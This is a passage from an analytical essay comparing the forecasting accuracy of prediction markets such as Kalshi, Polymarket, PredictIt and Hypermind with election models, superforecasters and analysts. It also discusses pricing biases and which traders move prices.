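| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 | $10 million |
| 24 House districts | 0.241 | 0.192 | – | $0.24 million |

The national result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns a single event. Donald Trump's average probability of winning was about 57% on Kalshi and 50 or 51% in the models. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.33 and the models about 0.25. Polymarket, a rival exchange, did better still, at 0.166, but one trader had reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump there, and Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much this raised the price. The 56 state results also tend to move together, so they aren't independent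 tests.

Kalshi's markets on House districts suggest that prices may forecast poorly when few people trade. They scored hardly better than always forecasting 0.5, and somebody who bet against them using FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar. These markets were open for only six days, so the size of the gap between Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight is uncertain.

The models also differ from the weighted polls in the rest of this comparison because they turn surveys of voting intentions into probabilities, whereas the tournament's polls asked people what they thought would happen. The closest recent comparison of a market with people's own forecasts is Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, which covers interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159.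 Choosing forecasters by their records is an extreme form of weighting, since it gives everybody else a weight of zero. However, Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are nearly identical.

*Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that pay if a company's earnings exceed the analysts' consensus. Gómez-Cram says in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that on the day before the announcement, the markets' yes-or-no forecasts were right 78% of the time and the analysts' 62%. If 75% of companies beat the consensus, someone who always answered "yes" would be nearly as accurate as the market without knowing anything about the companies. The analysts also update their forecasts infrequently, so part of the market's advantage may come from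 fresher information.

Several studies find systematic errors in market prices, but not all of these would mislead an organiser who chooses A when the price is above 50% and B when it is below. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones win too rarely for their buyers to break even, while expensive ones yield small profits. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. Such errors make the price a poor estimate of the probability but leave it on the correct side of 50%.

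A bias towards one answer is more serious. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades, found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets where the answer is usually "no". *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that markets on whether people will achieve their own goals overestimate their success, and argues that such a distortion can persist when few informed traders bet against it. If the right probability is 0.47 and optimism raises the price to 0.52, the organiser makes the wrong choice. As a precaution, the organiser could run one market on whether a project will finish on time and another on whether it will be late, and suspect a bias if the two prices add up to more than 1.

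### Who moves the price

Averages over a whole exchange don't show whether it gives more weight to people who know more, but records of individual accounts come closer. Gómez-Cram and three co-authors analysed 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. According to Gómez-Cram, about 3% of accounts make profits persistently, and their trades account for most of the movement of prices towards the eventual outcome. The other accounts generate most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and their losses fund the informed minority's profits. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same paper, adds that the skilled traders tend to react first to new information.

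Crane and Strumpf found a similar divide on Kalshi. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the lowest returns. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. Those with more than 5,000 trades earned the highest returns. The prices depended mainly on people who seem to have traded for profit rather than to support a candidate. This counters critics' argument that the prices must be biased because 86% of the traders were men and half were under 30.

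So large markets give unequal influence, and much of it goes to people with better information. This is not the same as weighting by competence, because a market rewards people for knowing something before the price reflects it. Someone who buys A at 0.97 will nearly always be right, but adds almost nothing to what the group knows. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* describes a paper in which more accurate traders were no more profitable, because they tended to trade after the price already reflected the news. Automated traders did well mainly because they entered markets early. They also earned the gap between buying and selling prices, which requires no opinion about the answer, so their wealth would be a poor guide to their competence.

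In the Good Judgment Project's market, which recorded both profits and stated beliefs, the correlation between the accuracy of people's beliefs and their earnings was 0.55. Earnings therefore partly indicated who forecast well, but left most of the variation unexplained. Ten of the 535 traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered. Atanasov also reports that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily, and that poll members who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than the rest. Both findings count against the assumption that traders know how much to stake given their evidence. People may find it easier to judge their confidence in a single answer, which did help the small groups in the experiments described earlier, than their expertise relative to others.

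The evidence is mixed on whether an organiser should limit each trader's stake. PredictIt, an exchange that allows at most $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race, worse than the four markets without such a cap but better than the three models. Crane and Strumpf think the cap prevents profit-seeking traders from setting the price. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, so political preferences affected how people traded. But the accuracy comparison again depends on one election, and PredictIt's high fees may also have contributed to its worse score.

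Hypermind, a play-money exchange, gives everyone the same starting amount and never adds to it, so successful traders gradually gain influence. Hypermind itself reports that it is about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi. A firm could copy this arrangement cheaply, but it would need many questions before differences in wealth began to reflect skill rather than luck, and by then the weaker traders would have little money left to bet on what they know.
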